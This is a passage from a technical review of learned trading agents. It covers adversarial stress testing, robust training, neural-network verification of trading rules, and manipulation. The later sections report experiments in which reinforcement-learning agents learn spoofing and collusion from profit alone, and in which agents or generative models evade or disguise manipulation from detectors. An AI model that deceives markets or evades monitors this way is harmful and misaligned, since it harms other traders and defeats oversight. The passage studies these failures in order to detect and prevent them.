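| 0.5 | 8.07 | 319% |

The policy is the same in every row, but a developer could call it robust by reporting only the result for 0.01, or dangerous by reporting only the result for 0.5. Reporting the whole table lets readers decide for themselves which values are plausible.

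The choice of distance also affects which failures a search finds. In this study, the distance between two paths is the largest price difference on any date. A path that alternates daily between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the original is therefore no further from it than a path that differs by 0.1 on only one date, although the alternation adds a price move of 0.2 every day. A search with this distance will tend to find jagged markets rather than long declines.

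In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) derive the limit from how fast markets change. If the distribution of market paths moves by at most ϱ from one period to the next, data from five periods ago can be up to 5ϱ away from the coming period. The limit has to cover this distance, plus an allowance for the limited number of recorded paths. They prove that the coming market then falls within the limit with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that the distribution never moves by more than ϱ in one period, which may not hold in a crash.

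### Harmful inputs for a forecasting system

Developers can also keep each input within its historical range. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) did this for eight randomly chosen S&P 500 stocks. Its neural networks learned only to forecast the day's return, using past prices and 13 measures of Twitter posts about the company. A fixed rule, rather than a learned policy, then bought the stock in the morning and sold it in the afternoon if the forecast was high enough.

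The search used gradients to find the Twitter measures that most influenced a forecast, then changed them step by step. For the cable company Charter Communications, it looked for changes that raised the average forecast. One trading rule was to buy on any positive forecast, and a more cautious one was to buy only on an unusually high forecast.

| Trading rule | Days traded, original inputs | Days traded, changed inputs | Average return per trade, original | Average return per trade, changed |
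|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive forecast | 40.0% | 74.7% | 0.32% | 0.17% |
| Unusually high forecast | 7.4% | 26.3% | 0.73% | 0.27% |

Less accurate forecasts did not always reduce trading returns. For the car-parts maker BorgWarner, changes that made the network less certain also made its forecasts slightly less accurate, but the first rule's return rose from 4.3% to 8.7%. A mistaken forecast can prevent a losing trade, so a search for forecasting errors can miss the conditions that cause losses.

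Searching directly for losses is harder because a small change in the forecast usually leaves the trade unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to guide the search. The same problem arises when an agent chooses between whole orders.

Keeping each input within its historical range also does not guarantee a plausible combination of inputs. The search changed one measure at a time and checked only that measure's range, so it could raise the share of positive posts without lowering the negative or neutral shares, even though the three must add up to 100%. Because the system still traded at recorded prices, the experiment tested its response to misleading inputs rather than to a new market.

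### An adversary that can only send orders

The adversary in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* avoids both difficulties. It learns by trial and error, so it needs no gradient through the target agent's choices. It can affect the target only by trading on the same simulated exchange, so every order book it creates could appear on that exchange.

The study tested a simple agent, an agent that combined three learning algorithms, and an industrial agent. Each traded for 50 simulated days in each of three versions of the ABIDES simulator. With the adversary present, the agents' average reward fell from 0.62 to −0.71, and their total returns fell by 64% to 95%. The industrial agent lost the smallest share of its returns.

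Direct trades with the adversary accounted for only 10% to 18% of the agents' losses. Most of the harm came from how the agents responded to the altered order book. The adversary itself lost 14% to 43% of its portfolio, so a real trader would need another source of profit to make such behaviour worthwhile. The size of the losses depends on how realistically the simulator reacts to orders.

### Training a market maker against an opponent

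If an adversary can find an agent's weaknesses, training against it may remove them. Spooner and Savani, in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), turned market making into a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the market maker is an equal loss for the adversary. At each of 200 steps, the market maker chooses how far from the current price to place a buy order and a sell order. The adversary observes the market maker's inventory and chooses three features of the market: the price trend *b*, and the numbers *A* and *k* in the formula for the rate at which orders trade,

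λ = *A*e^(−*k*δ)

where δ is the order's distance from the price. In the ordinary market, *A* is 140 and *k* is 1.5, so an order that stays 0.7 from the price trades about 49 times in a full game. The adversary can reduce *A* to 105 and raise *k* to 1.875, which cuts this to about 28. It can also set a trend of up to 5 in either direction. If the market maker holds ten units throughout a game with a trend of −5, it loses about 50 on them.

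Spooner and Savani proved that a one-step version of the game has an equilibrium in which the adversary chooses values at the ends of its ranges, moving the price against the inventory as strongly as the rules allow. The ranges therefore determine how severe the test is, as ε does in the search above.

The table compares four ways of training. In the random market, the three values change from game to game but do not respond to the market maker.

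| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation of wealth | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| Random market | 66.7 | 11.8 | 7.1 |
| Adversary controls the trend | 65.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary market, small inventory penalty | 66.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

The market maker trained against the adversary learned to hold little inventory, although its reward did not penalize holding it. Training in the ordinary market, where prices have no trend, gives it little reason to learn this. But the last row shows that a small inventory penalty in the reward had almost the same effect without an adversary. Adversaries that controlled only *A* or only *k* did not make the results steadier.

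Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and tested the trained agents in the ordinary market. This shows how much performance the agents lose there by being trained for robustness.

| Training | Average return | Standard deviation | Average minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 66.8 | 11.3 | 44.3 |
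| Random market | 61.0 | 4.1 | 52.8 |
| Adversary controls all three values | 57.7 | 3.5 | 50.8 |

Training against the adversary lowered the average return by about 14% but made the results much steadier. Random variation provided most of that steadiness with a smaller loss of return, whereas it had made almost no difference in Spooner and Savani's experiment. The benefit of an adversary over random variation therefore seems to depend on the learning algorithm and the details of training.

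### Adversaries in the 2026 studies

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (January 2026), Xia, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to take long, short or neutral positions in nine exchange-traded funds while an adversary altered market conditions. The adversary changes 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates, and a generative network turns these into price histories. The trading agent cannot observe the changes, so it has to form a belief about the state of the market from prices. Each side trains against an average of the other's past policies, which keeps the two from endlessly adapting to each other's latest policy.

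The agents were trained on data up to 2017 and tested on real prices from 2021 to 2024. The table shows the annual return for three of the funds, with the largest fall from a peak in brackets.

| Training | S&P 500 fund | Gold fund | Industrial metals fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 7.9% (19.6%) | 5.4% (12.8%) | 13.6% (33.3%) |
| Random changes to the indicators | 7.2% (17.6%) | 7.8% (15.5%) | 13.0% (24.2%) |
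| Adversary changes the indicators | 12.3% (12.0%) | 9.0% (8.3%) | 26.0% (11.0%) |
| Adversary adds noise to the agent's observations | 8.1% (16.1%) | 1.4% (2.8%) | 6.5% (11.9%) |

The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds. In the last row, where the adversary did not have to produce a coherent market, the agent became so cautious on gold and metals that it avoided large losses but also gave up most of the profit. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the missing market generator.

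The paper's abstract mentions extreme events such as the COVID pandemic, but the case study covers the volatile markets of 2022. The validation years included the crash of March 2020, so the results are not an independent test on that crash. The method also did not prevent large losses everywhere, and the agent's largest fall on a natural gas fund was 49%.

In a hedging study that appeared in October 2026, Schneider and colleagues let an adversary change the training paths in two ways. It can give some paths more weight, and it can alter the paths themselves. Suppose a policy loses 1 on each of three paths and 5 on a fourth, for an average loss of 2. If the adversary raises the fourth path's weight from a quarter to a half, the average loss becomes 3. Reweighting only emphasises bad markets that are already in the data, while altering the paths creates new ones close to them.

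The test market changed gradually over eight periods. The researchers trained the policies on the first five and used the sixth to choose the adversary's limits. The table shows results from the eighth, the furthest from the training periods.

| Training | Average loss in the worst cases | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 8.99 | −4.53 |
| Adversary changes the weights | 8.13 | −4.56 |
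| Adversary alters the paths | 7.81 | −4.59 |
| Both | 7.27 | −4.57 |

Using both powers reduced the worst-case loss by 19.2%. The average result became about 1% worse, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Schneider and colleagues also tested the method on simulated markets fitted to the prices of five large U.S. stocks, with two training set-ups for each. The method reduced risk in six of the ten comparisons, made no difference in three and increased risk in one. The training and validation periods included deeper falls than the test period, so these comparisons did not test the method in a worse crisis.

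The benefit of adversarial training can also depend on the amount of data. With 5,000 training paths, He and colleagues found that an adversary reduced the average hedging loss from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, ordinary and adversarial training both gave about 1.95. They also tested policies on real prices of five stocks from March 9, 2020. When the training market had fixed parameters, adversarial training improved the result for all five stocks. When the parameters already varied, it improved the result for three and made it slightly worse for two. All five stocks went through the same crisis, so these results are far from independent.

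### Keeping some adversaries for the test

An agent's good score against the adversary it trained with is weak evidence that it can handle others. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* cites earlier work in which agents trained with particular partners or opponents came to depend on them and failed against different ones. For example, a market maker may learn to hold little inventory because its opponent always moves the price against it, but this does not prepare it for a trader who exploits the timing of its orders.

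Developers should therefore keep some adversaries out of training. The simplest check is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it. Spooner and Savani used such checks to see whether either player could still gain much by changing its strategy. But a new adversary with the same three controls can find only weaknesses those controls can expose. A stronger test would use an adversary that acts differently. Bai and colleagues describe one, developed by Gašperov and Kostanjčar in 2021, that displaces the market maker's own orders instead of changing the market around them.

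Developers also have to confirm that the held-out adversary is harmful. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) tested a market maker that had never trained in an adversarial market. A trained adversary controlled volatility and the rate at which orders arrived, but the market maker earned significantly more than in the fixed market. The paper suggests that the market maker had become adaptable by training alongside a robust competitor. Even so, an adversary that increases the agent's profit is a poor stress test. Developers could first check that the adversary causes losses for a simple agent with known weaknesses.

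A weak search can make a policy look safer than it is. At a limit of 0.5, one of He and colleagues' search methods found a loss of 7.54, while another found a loss of 8.07 for the same policy. When they let the second method change volatility as well as prices, it found a loss of only 7.74. It must have missed a worse market, because the 8.07 loss was still possible with volatility left unchanged.

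An agent can also appear robust because it hardly trades. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on cryptocurrency trading with clean, noisy and deliberately misleading price data. Seven models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 under every condition, probably because they traded very little or held their positions.

All the adversaries in these experiments tried to reduce the agent's profit or distort its decisions, so they may overlook an order that breaks a rule but makes money. Developers could instead reward the adversary each time the agent breaks the spread rule, which bans most market orders at very wide spreads. Even if the adversary never succeeded, that would not prove that the agent always obeys the rule.

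## Proving that a policy obeys a rule

A formal proof can rule out violations of the spread rule that an adversary might miss. This is because the verifier, the program that looks for the proof, analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of running the network on one state at a time.

### The spread rule as a question about single decisions

Step-wise verification covers one decision at a time. It checks whether any state *x* in a set *X* gives an output *f*(*x*) in the set *Y* of forbidden outputs.

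For the buying agent's spread rule, *X* covers spreads of 11 to 100 ticks with at least 30 seconds left, for every quantity and imbalance, and the forbidden output is a market order. If the network scores each possible action and the agent takes the one with the highest score, *Y* can be defined using a margin, which is the best score among actions without a market order minus the best score among actions with one. If the agent waits when the two scores are tied, it sends a market order only when the margin is negative, so *Y* is the set of all negative margins.

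Verifiers usually treat inputs as continuous, so *X* also includes a spread of 11.5 ticks, which cannot occur. A proof for all of *X* still covers every real spread. But a counterexample at 11.5 ticks may be a false alarm, and developers would have to check the policy at 11 and 12 ticks.

The urgency rule requires that the agent's market order not shrink when only the time left falls. This rule compares two decisions, so its query needs two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same quantity, spread and imbalance, but the second receives less time. *Y* contains the cases where the second copy's market order is smaller. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard file format for such queries could not express rules about several copies of one network until a new version appeared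 in 2026.

### A proof by interval bounds

Many policy networks are built from weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small example shows how a proof works. Let *x* be the spread, rescaled so that 0 means 11 ticks and 2 means 100 ticks, and suppose the margin in favour of waiting is

*m*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

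Interval arithmetic finds the lowest and highest value of each part and combines them.

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | Bounds on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The first row is inconclusive because the bounds allow a negative margin. The margin cannot actually be −1, because that would combine ReLU(*x*) = 0, which requires *x* to be 0, with ReLU(*x* − 1) = 1, which requires *x* to be 2. Splitting the range at *x* = 1 removes this impossible combination. The bounds on each half then rule out a negative margin, so the agent never sends a market order in the range.

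Researchers call this repeated splitting branch and bound. It works well with few inputs, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly as inputs are added. Cutting each of the buying agent's four inputs into ten ranges gives 10,000 pieces, while doing the same to a 40-number summary of the order book gives 10^40. Practical verifiers therefore choose carefully where to split and use tighter bounds to reduce the number of splits.

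### Tighter bounds and exact solvers

The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, *x* is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is just *x*. ReLU(*x* − 1) never rises above the line *x*/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. Therefore

*m*(*x*) ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0

This proves the rule without any splitting. Because *x* stays in both terms of the bound, it can't be 0 in one and 2 in the other.

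Any line α(*x* − 1) with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(*x* − 1), and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten its bounds. With α = 0, the upper bound on the margin is 2, but with α = 1 it falls to *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, which is the true maximum. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into pieces and adds the new restrictions to the calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the tool can process many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

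Exact solvers such as Marabou treat the query as a set of constraints. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. In the example, the margin is *x* when the second ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, so it is never negative. According to the Marabou team's description in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the tool combines this kind of complete analysis with bounding methods and splits the work to run in parallel.

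Given enough time, an exact solver can always determine whether a policy obeys a rule. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can exclude many patterns at once, although Marzari and colleagues note that the solvers' worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan, Amir and colleagues point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

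A decision tree is easier to verify because a computer only has to find the leaves that overlap with *X* and read their actions. Policies that combine many trees need special tools, such as the one in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### What current tools can handle

The 2026 competition gave 13 tools up to 3,373 queries in its main track. The table shows the four that settled the most.

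| Tool | Queries settled | Rules proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

In the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, bound-propagation tools consistently outperformed exact solvers on learned policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The comparison did not include Marabou.

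α,β-CROWN left only 209 queries unsettled in the competition's main track. The track included 400 queries about image classifiers with at least 2.5 million parameters, so α,β-CROWN must have settled at least 191 of them. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not mean that anyone verified it.

Such queries typically test whether tiny changes to one image could alter its label. The spread rule covers a much larger region, including nearly the full range of several inputs, so the size of image network that can be verified is a poor guide to what can be verified for a trading agent. Even small regions can be difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 image queries, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of them overall and on 14% of those for one of the six networks.

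The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, are a closer comparison. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, and some of the rules cover wide ranges of those inputs. When researchers first checked these networks, some queries took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Another group of queries required a rule to hold throughout a bounded state space for control networks with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A small execution agent with four inputs is similar in size to these networks, but an agent that observes 40 order-book numbers or remembers hundreds of messages is much less similar.

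### When a proof is wrong

Developers can check a counterexample by running the policy on it, but they have no equally simple way to catch a wrongly reported proof. Ladner and colleagues therefore included networks with hidden counterexamples and others whose correct answers were known in advance. In the longer term, they want to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Developers can also run two unrelated verifiers, although both may use the same method and make the same mistakes.

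Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. In the small example, the margin is exactly zero at a spread of 11 ticks, so a rounding error of one millionth could make it negative, and the agent would then send a forbidden order. Near-ties are common in trading policies, so developers should prove that the margin always exceeds the largest possible rounding error.

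The proof must also cover every step between the network and the exchange. In Cheridito and Weiss's 2026 paper on market making, for example, the agent turns fractions into whole lots after the network has run. A proof about the fractions alone would not show how many lots the agent sends. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the developers need a new proof each time they retrain.

### Finding where a rule holds

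Developers can also use a verifier's yes-or-no answers to learn how a policy behaves. Suppose the buying agent violates the spread rule when the spread is 11 ticks. They can ask whether the rule holds from 56 ticks upwards, then try a higher or lower threshold depending on the answer. About seven queries are enough to find the lowest threshold from 11 to 100 ticks at which the proof succeeds, if there is one.

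In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used this kind of search on Aurora, a learned policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They trained several versions of the policy to about the same average reward and looked for poor network conditions in which each one failed to slow down. Failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent congestion measurements in some versions, and on the absolute size of the measurements in others. Comparing rewards could not have shown that the versions had learned different rules for conditions outside their training.

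Other tools map the whole set of states in which a policy breaks a rule, which is harder than finding one counterexample. On one aircraft task in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds with no errors, while a probabilistic one, RF-ProVe, found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. For a trading agent, such a map might show that all the violations occur at spreads of 11 to 14 ticks when the imbalance is above 0.8.

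A verifier can also prove an explanation. Bassan and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs whose values guarantee the action, whatever the other inputs are. If the agent waits with a spread of 15 ticks and five minutes left, a verifier could check whether those two values are enough to make it wait for every quantity and every imbalance. If they are, a proof supports the explanation "it waited because the spread was wide and it had time." This explains only the policy's choice in that situation, and the policy may wait for other reasons elsewhere.

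### Probabilities and policies that choose at random

When a full proof takes too long, developers can use a probabilistic bound instead. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which combines linear bounds with sampling theory to put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action within a region of states. This can handle larger problems, but it allows a small part of the region to remain unsafe. The agent could still encounter those unsafe states often, because a new market regime or another trader could keep it there.

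Some policies still choose actions at random after training. Their networks usually give every action a probability above zero, so the agent could break the spread rule in any state where a market order is possible. Developers can make the agent always choose the most probable action in live trading and verify that version, or they can prove an upper limit on the probability that it breaks the rule.

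Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a market order is at most 0.1% in every state in *X*. The spread rule applies to at most 58 of the agent's 60 decisions, because two come in the last 30 seconds. The chance of at least one violation during the whole order is then at most

1 − 0.999^58 ≈ 5.6%

A limit that looks strict for one decision can therefore be weak for a whole order. But this calculation needs no model of the market, because the limit holds in every state the agent could encounter.

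### Whole trajectories need a model of the market

Multi-step verification checks whether any sequence of decisions and market responses can break a rule. It is needed for the volume cap, which limits the agent's purchases to 10% of the shares traded in any minute.

The buying agent makes six decisions a minute, so developers can represent one minute of trading by joining six copies of its network. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the method. Constraints connect each state and action to the next state, which becomes the input to the next copy. Some constraints are simple, such as reducing the time left by ten seconds. Others have to describe the market, including how many shares other people trade, how quickly the spread can change and how many of the agent's limit orders fill.

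Suppose a step-wise proof shows that the agent never buys more than 25 shares per decision, including any limit orders that fill. It can then buy at most 150 shares in six decisions. If the market model assumes that at least 2,000 shares trade each minute, the cap is at least 200 and the agent always obeys it. But if only 1,200 shares trade in a quiet minute, the cap is 120 and the agent can exceed it. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to that market because the assumption about trading volume is false there.

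A looser model allows more market responses, so a proof covers more markets but is harder to obtain. Amir and colleagues showed that some useful rules can be proved with only a loose model. They studied Aurora, which decides how fast to send data using three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. Its environment is uncertain in much the same way as a market, because sending data faster can itself cause congestion. Their model mainly required nine of the ten observations to carry over from one decision to the next.

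The researchers wanted to prove that Aurora eventually slows down if network conditions stay poor. They could not check every run because a run can last forever. Instead, they used *k*-induction, which looks for *k* consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which the desired action never happens. If there is no such sequence, the policy cannot avoid the action forever. If there is one, the result is inconclusive because the sequence may begin in a state that the system never reaches. The researchers then try a larger *k*.

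The proof succeeded with *k* = 5 after about 4.5 hours on a desktop computer, even though Aurora's network had only 48 hidden neurons. A similar proof, that Aurora eventually speeds up when conditions stay excellent, needed *k* = 2 and took a few seconds. Developers of an execution agent could use the same method to check that it never waits for, say, six decisions in a row near the deadline. Passing this check would not prove that the agent buys everything in time, because that also depends on how many shares are for sale.

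Longer sequences are harder to verify. Bassan and colleagues point out that joining *k* copies makes the network *k* times larger and may make verification exponentially slower. Methods that use bounds can avoid some of this slowdown, but their bounds become looser at each step. For example, if the verifier uses only the fact that the buying agent takes between 0 and 25 shares per decision, the quantity left is between 975 and 1,000 after one decision. After 40 decisions, it is between 0 and 1,000, so the bound no longer excludes any possible quantity.

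In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended this kind of analysis to policies that choose actions at random. They group similar states, calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group, and combine these with a model of the environment to get an upper bound on the probability of failure within *k* steps. In their model, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, whereas an order sent to a market can have many results. They note that other sources of chance could be added. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) states that these methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. Its own method builds only the part of the model that the policy can reach.

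A learned market simulator would be a poor choice for the model. The generators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested are very large networks, and they produce hundreds of messages between one injected order and the next. A verifier would have to analyse the generation of every message, and a successful proof would apply only to a simulated market whose reaction to large orders is known to be wrong.

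### Trading venues and hand-written algorithms

Finance already uses formal proofs on systems with human-written rules. Imandra, a company that makes automated reasoning software, has analysed the designs of trading venues. According to Basar (2019), in *Imandra Explains “Black-Box” Financial Algos*, the company's founders are Denis Ignatovich, a former head of central risk trading at Deutsche Bank in London, and the mathematician Grant Passmore.

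Imandra's *Case Study* (2015) followed a $14 million settlement between UBS and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission over the bank's dark pool, a trading venue that does not display its waiting orders. Imandra translated the rules UBS had filed with the regulator into a formal model. Imandra says its software can prove fairness properties of such designs automatically, and its *AI Case Study* reports further potential problems in the design UBS had filed.

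Written rules allow proof by induction, which is rarely available for a neural network. Imandra's *AI Creating Safe and Fair Markets* gives the example of a program that sorts a list. The proof shows that the program works for an empty list, and that if it works for any list, it also works when the list has one more item. It therefore covers every possible list. A venue ranks waiting orders in a similar way, so one proof can cover an order book of any length. Passmore (2024) places order routers and trading algorithms in the same "stack of financial algorithms" as venues. Imandra's tools support both induction and counterexamples that developers can run.

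A proof can follow the purpose and structure of a written rule such as "earlier orders trade first". A neural network's weights are also known exactly, but its behaviour comes from thousands of sums and ReLUs, none of which needs to have a meaning of its own, so the verifier has to work through the arithmetic.

A proof about a trading venue's design may not hold for the live system, because the two may differ. Imandra proposed that IEX, a U.S. exchange operator, run its formal design on each day's trading data and report any disagreement with the live system to the regulator. The same check would suit a learned agent, whose live orders should match those of the verified network.

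The two kinds of proof could also be combined. An exchange's matching rules are written down, so a multi-step model of an execution agent can include them exactly. Only the behavior of other traders is then uncertain in the model.

### No published proof for an order-placing agent

There appears to be no published solver proof that a reinforcement-learning policy obeys a rule when it places orders. The closest result concerns networks that divide money among assets. In *Reducing Return Volatility in Neural Network-Based Asset Allocation*, Stevinson (2024) summarises work with Alessio Lomuscio that used verification to look for "allocation spikes", large changes in a portfolio caused by small changes in the market data.

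Networks with standard training did well on past data, but small changes to their inputs could shift the allocation by more than 30% in over half of their decisions and reduce returns by up to 28%. Training that takes the verifier's bounds into account produced considerably more stable networks. These checks can reveal sensitivity to noise, but they cover only small changes around given market data. A network that passes could still behave badly in market conditions far from that data.

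In *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026) instead check each trade that a learned portfolio policy proposes. Their certificate applies to the trade that goes ahead and does not prove that the policy itself obeys a rule.

Existing tools should be able to produce a step-wise proof for a small agent like the buying agent. It has four inputs, one fewer than the aircraft networks that verifiers have analysed for years, and the spread rule needs no model of the market. Network size therefore does not fully explain why nobody has published a proof for an execution agent.

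## Manipulation and collusion that profit alone can teach

A verifier can check the spread rule because the rule depends only on the state and the order. The ban on spoofing is harder to write as a property. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so as to mislead other traders about supply or demand. An honest trader can place the same order and cancel it for a good reason, so no single order shows whether the trader was spoofing.

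Bacoyannis and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent does not learn a ban on deceptive trading from its reward, and that training will favour deception if it earns the most. Training can also favour tacit collusion, in which competing traders keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement.

### Why deception can pay

Spoofing exploits traders who react to the lengths of the order queues. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured these reactions in Nasdaq data from April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the bid queue was at least twice as long as the ask queue as in the reverse case. A sell order at Cisco's best ask had a 17.7% chance of trading within five seconds when the bid queue was at least twice as long, and a 6.7% chance in the reverse case.

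A trader who makes demand look stronger than it is can sell sooner. A learning agent's reward is the same whether the demand was real or the agent's own orders created the impression of it.

### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether an agent would discover spoofing without being told. His simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its records to train a detector that scores any sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

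He then trained agents by Q-learning to maximize trading profit. One could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing. Another could also place waiting buy orders and cancel them. Two further agents had the same choices, but the detector guided their training. The table gives average results per simulated day.

| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Result for the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
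| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner without waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with waiting orders | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with detector-adjusted rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| The same, with detector-adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The third agent learned to spoof, although its reward did not refer to spoofing. Its extra profit over the second agent does not isolate the gain from deception, because the second agent could not use any waiting orders, even honest ones. Byrd had also confirmed beforehand that a spoofing rule could work with the actions he provided, so the agent had only a small set of possibilities to search.

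The first method of guidance multiplies the reward from a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. The second method adjusts the value of each possible action before the agent chooses, multiplying it by one minus the score that the action would produce. This can backfire when values are negative. An action worth −2 with a score of 0.9 becomes worth −0.2, which makes the agent more likely to choose it.

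Both methods cut the detector's score by about 90% or more. But the order-book traders still lost over 47 times as much to the guided agents as to the learner without waiting orders. Honest waiting orders may be very profitable against such traders, or the guided agents may have found a form of deception that the detector misses. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it used the same detector to guide the training and grade the result. Byrd warns that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognizes.

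Evasion is a realistic concern. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a generative model learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated variation and selection, found a different kind of manipulation, the pump-and-dump, in an artificial market with trend followers. The manipulator pushes the price up and then sells to those who followed.

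Another way to discourage manipulation is to subtract a fine from the reward. In a talk on a model of spoofing, Cartea (2020) reported that traders rely less on spoofing as the expected fine rises. The expected fine is the size of the fine times the chance of detection. If a deception earns $1,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to make the deception unprofitable. In training, this method also depends on a good detector.

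### When the best policy is a manipulative one

Byrd's result might be specific to one learning algorithm. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas avoid this objection by directly calculating the best policy for a market maker. Any algorithm that learns well enough would learn this policy. The market maker observes its inventory and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Its reward is trading profit minus a penalty for holding inventory, and none of its actions is manipulative by itself.

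The model fitted to six Nasdaq stocks, with a decision every 5, 1 or 0.5 seconds, had a manipulative best policy for some range of inventory penalties in all 18 combinations of stock and interval. Manipulation was less common when the penalty was larger, because a misleading order can trade by accident and leave the market maker with unwanted inventory. Above a certain penalty, the best policy never manipulates while the market maker holds inventory. Manipulation also stops being worthwhile as the spread approaches zero.

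The inventory penalty that developers choose may therefore also determine whether their agent manipulates the market. Spooner and Savani found that a small penalty made a market maker's results much steadier, but they did not test whether it prevented manipulation.

The main calculation assumes that a large order always tilts the order book in the intended direction. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the result held for most of the stocks even if the order failed 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it held only if failures were rarer, between 4% and 20%. The model also omits fines and other traders who learn to ignore misleading orders, so it probably overstates how long manipulation would stay profitable.

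### The difficulty of intent

The U.S. Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing by the trader's "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so an agent's accidental spoofing may not break this law. The definition covers only commodity markets, but Cartea and colleagues point to European rules and U.S. securities law that can apply to misleading orders more generally.

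They used a measurable proxy for "intent", calculating the market maker's expected future reward if a given order trades and if it does not. Suppose the expected reward is 0.2 ticks if the order trades and 0.5 ticks if it does not. The market maker then does better if nobody accepts its offer, as one would expect of a spoofer.

In one state examined, the best policy for Amazon's shares was manipulative only when the market maker did better if its misleading order traded. It could then quickly reverse the trade in the tilted market. For Cisco, manipulation also occurred when the market maker did better if the order did not trade. García Arenas therefore reserves the word "spoofing" for this second kind. A test based only on the intent to cancel would miss the first kind, although both mislead other traders.

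### How traders can gain by holding back

Unlike shops, informed traders collude by trading less. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth 12 ticks more than its price, and each lot that either buys raises the price for both by one tick.

| Lots bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 ticks | 16 | 16 |
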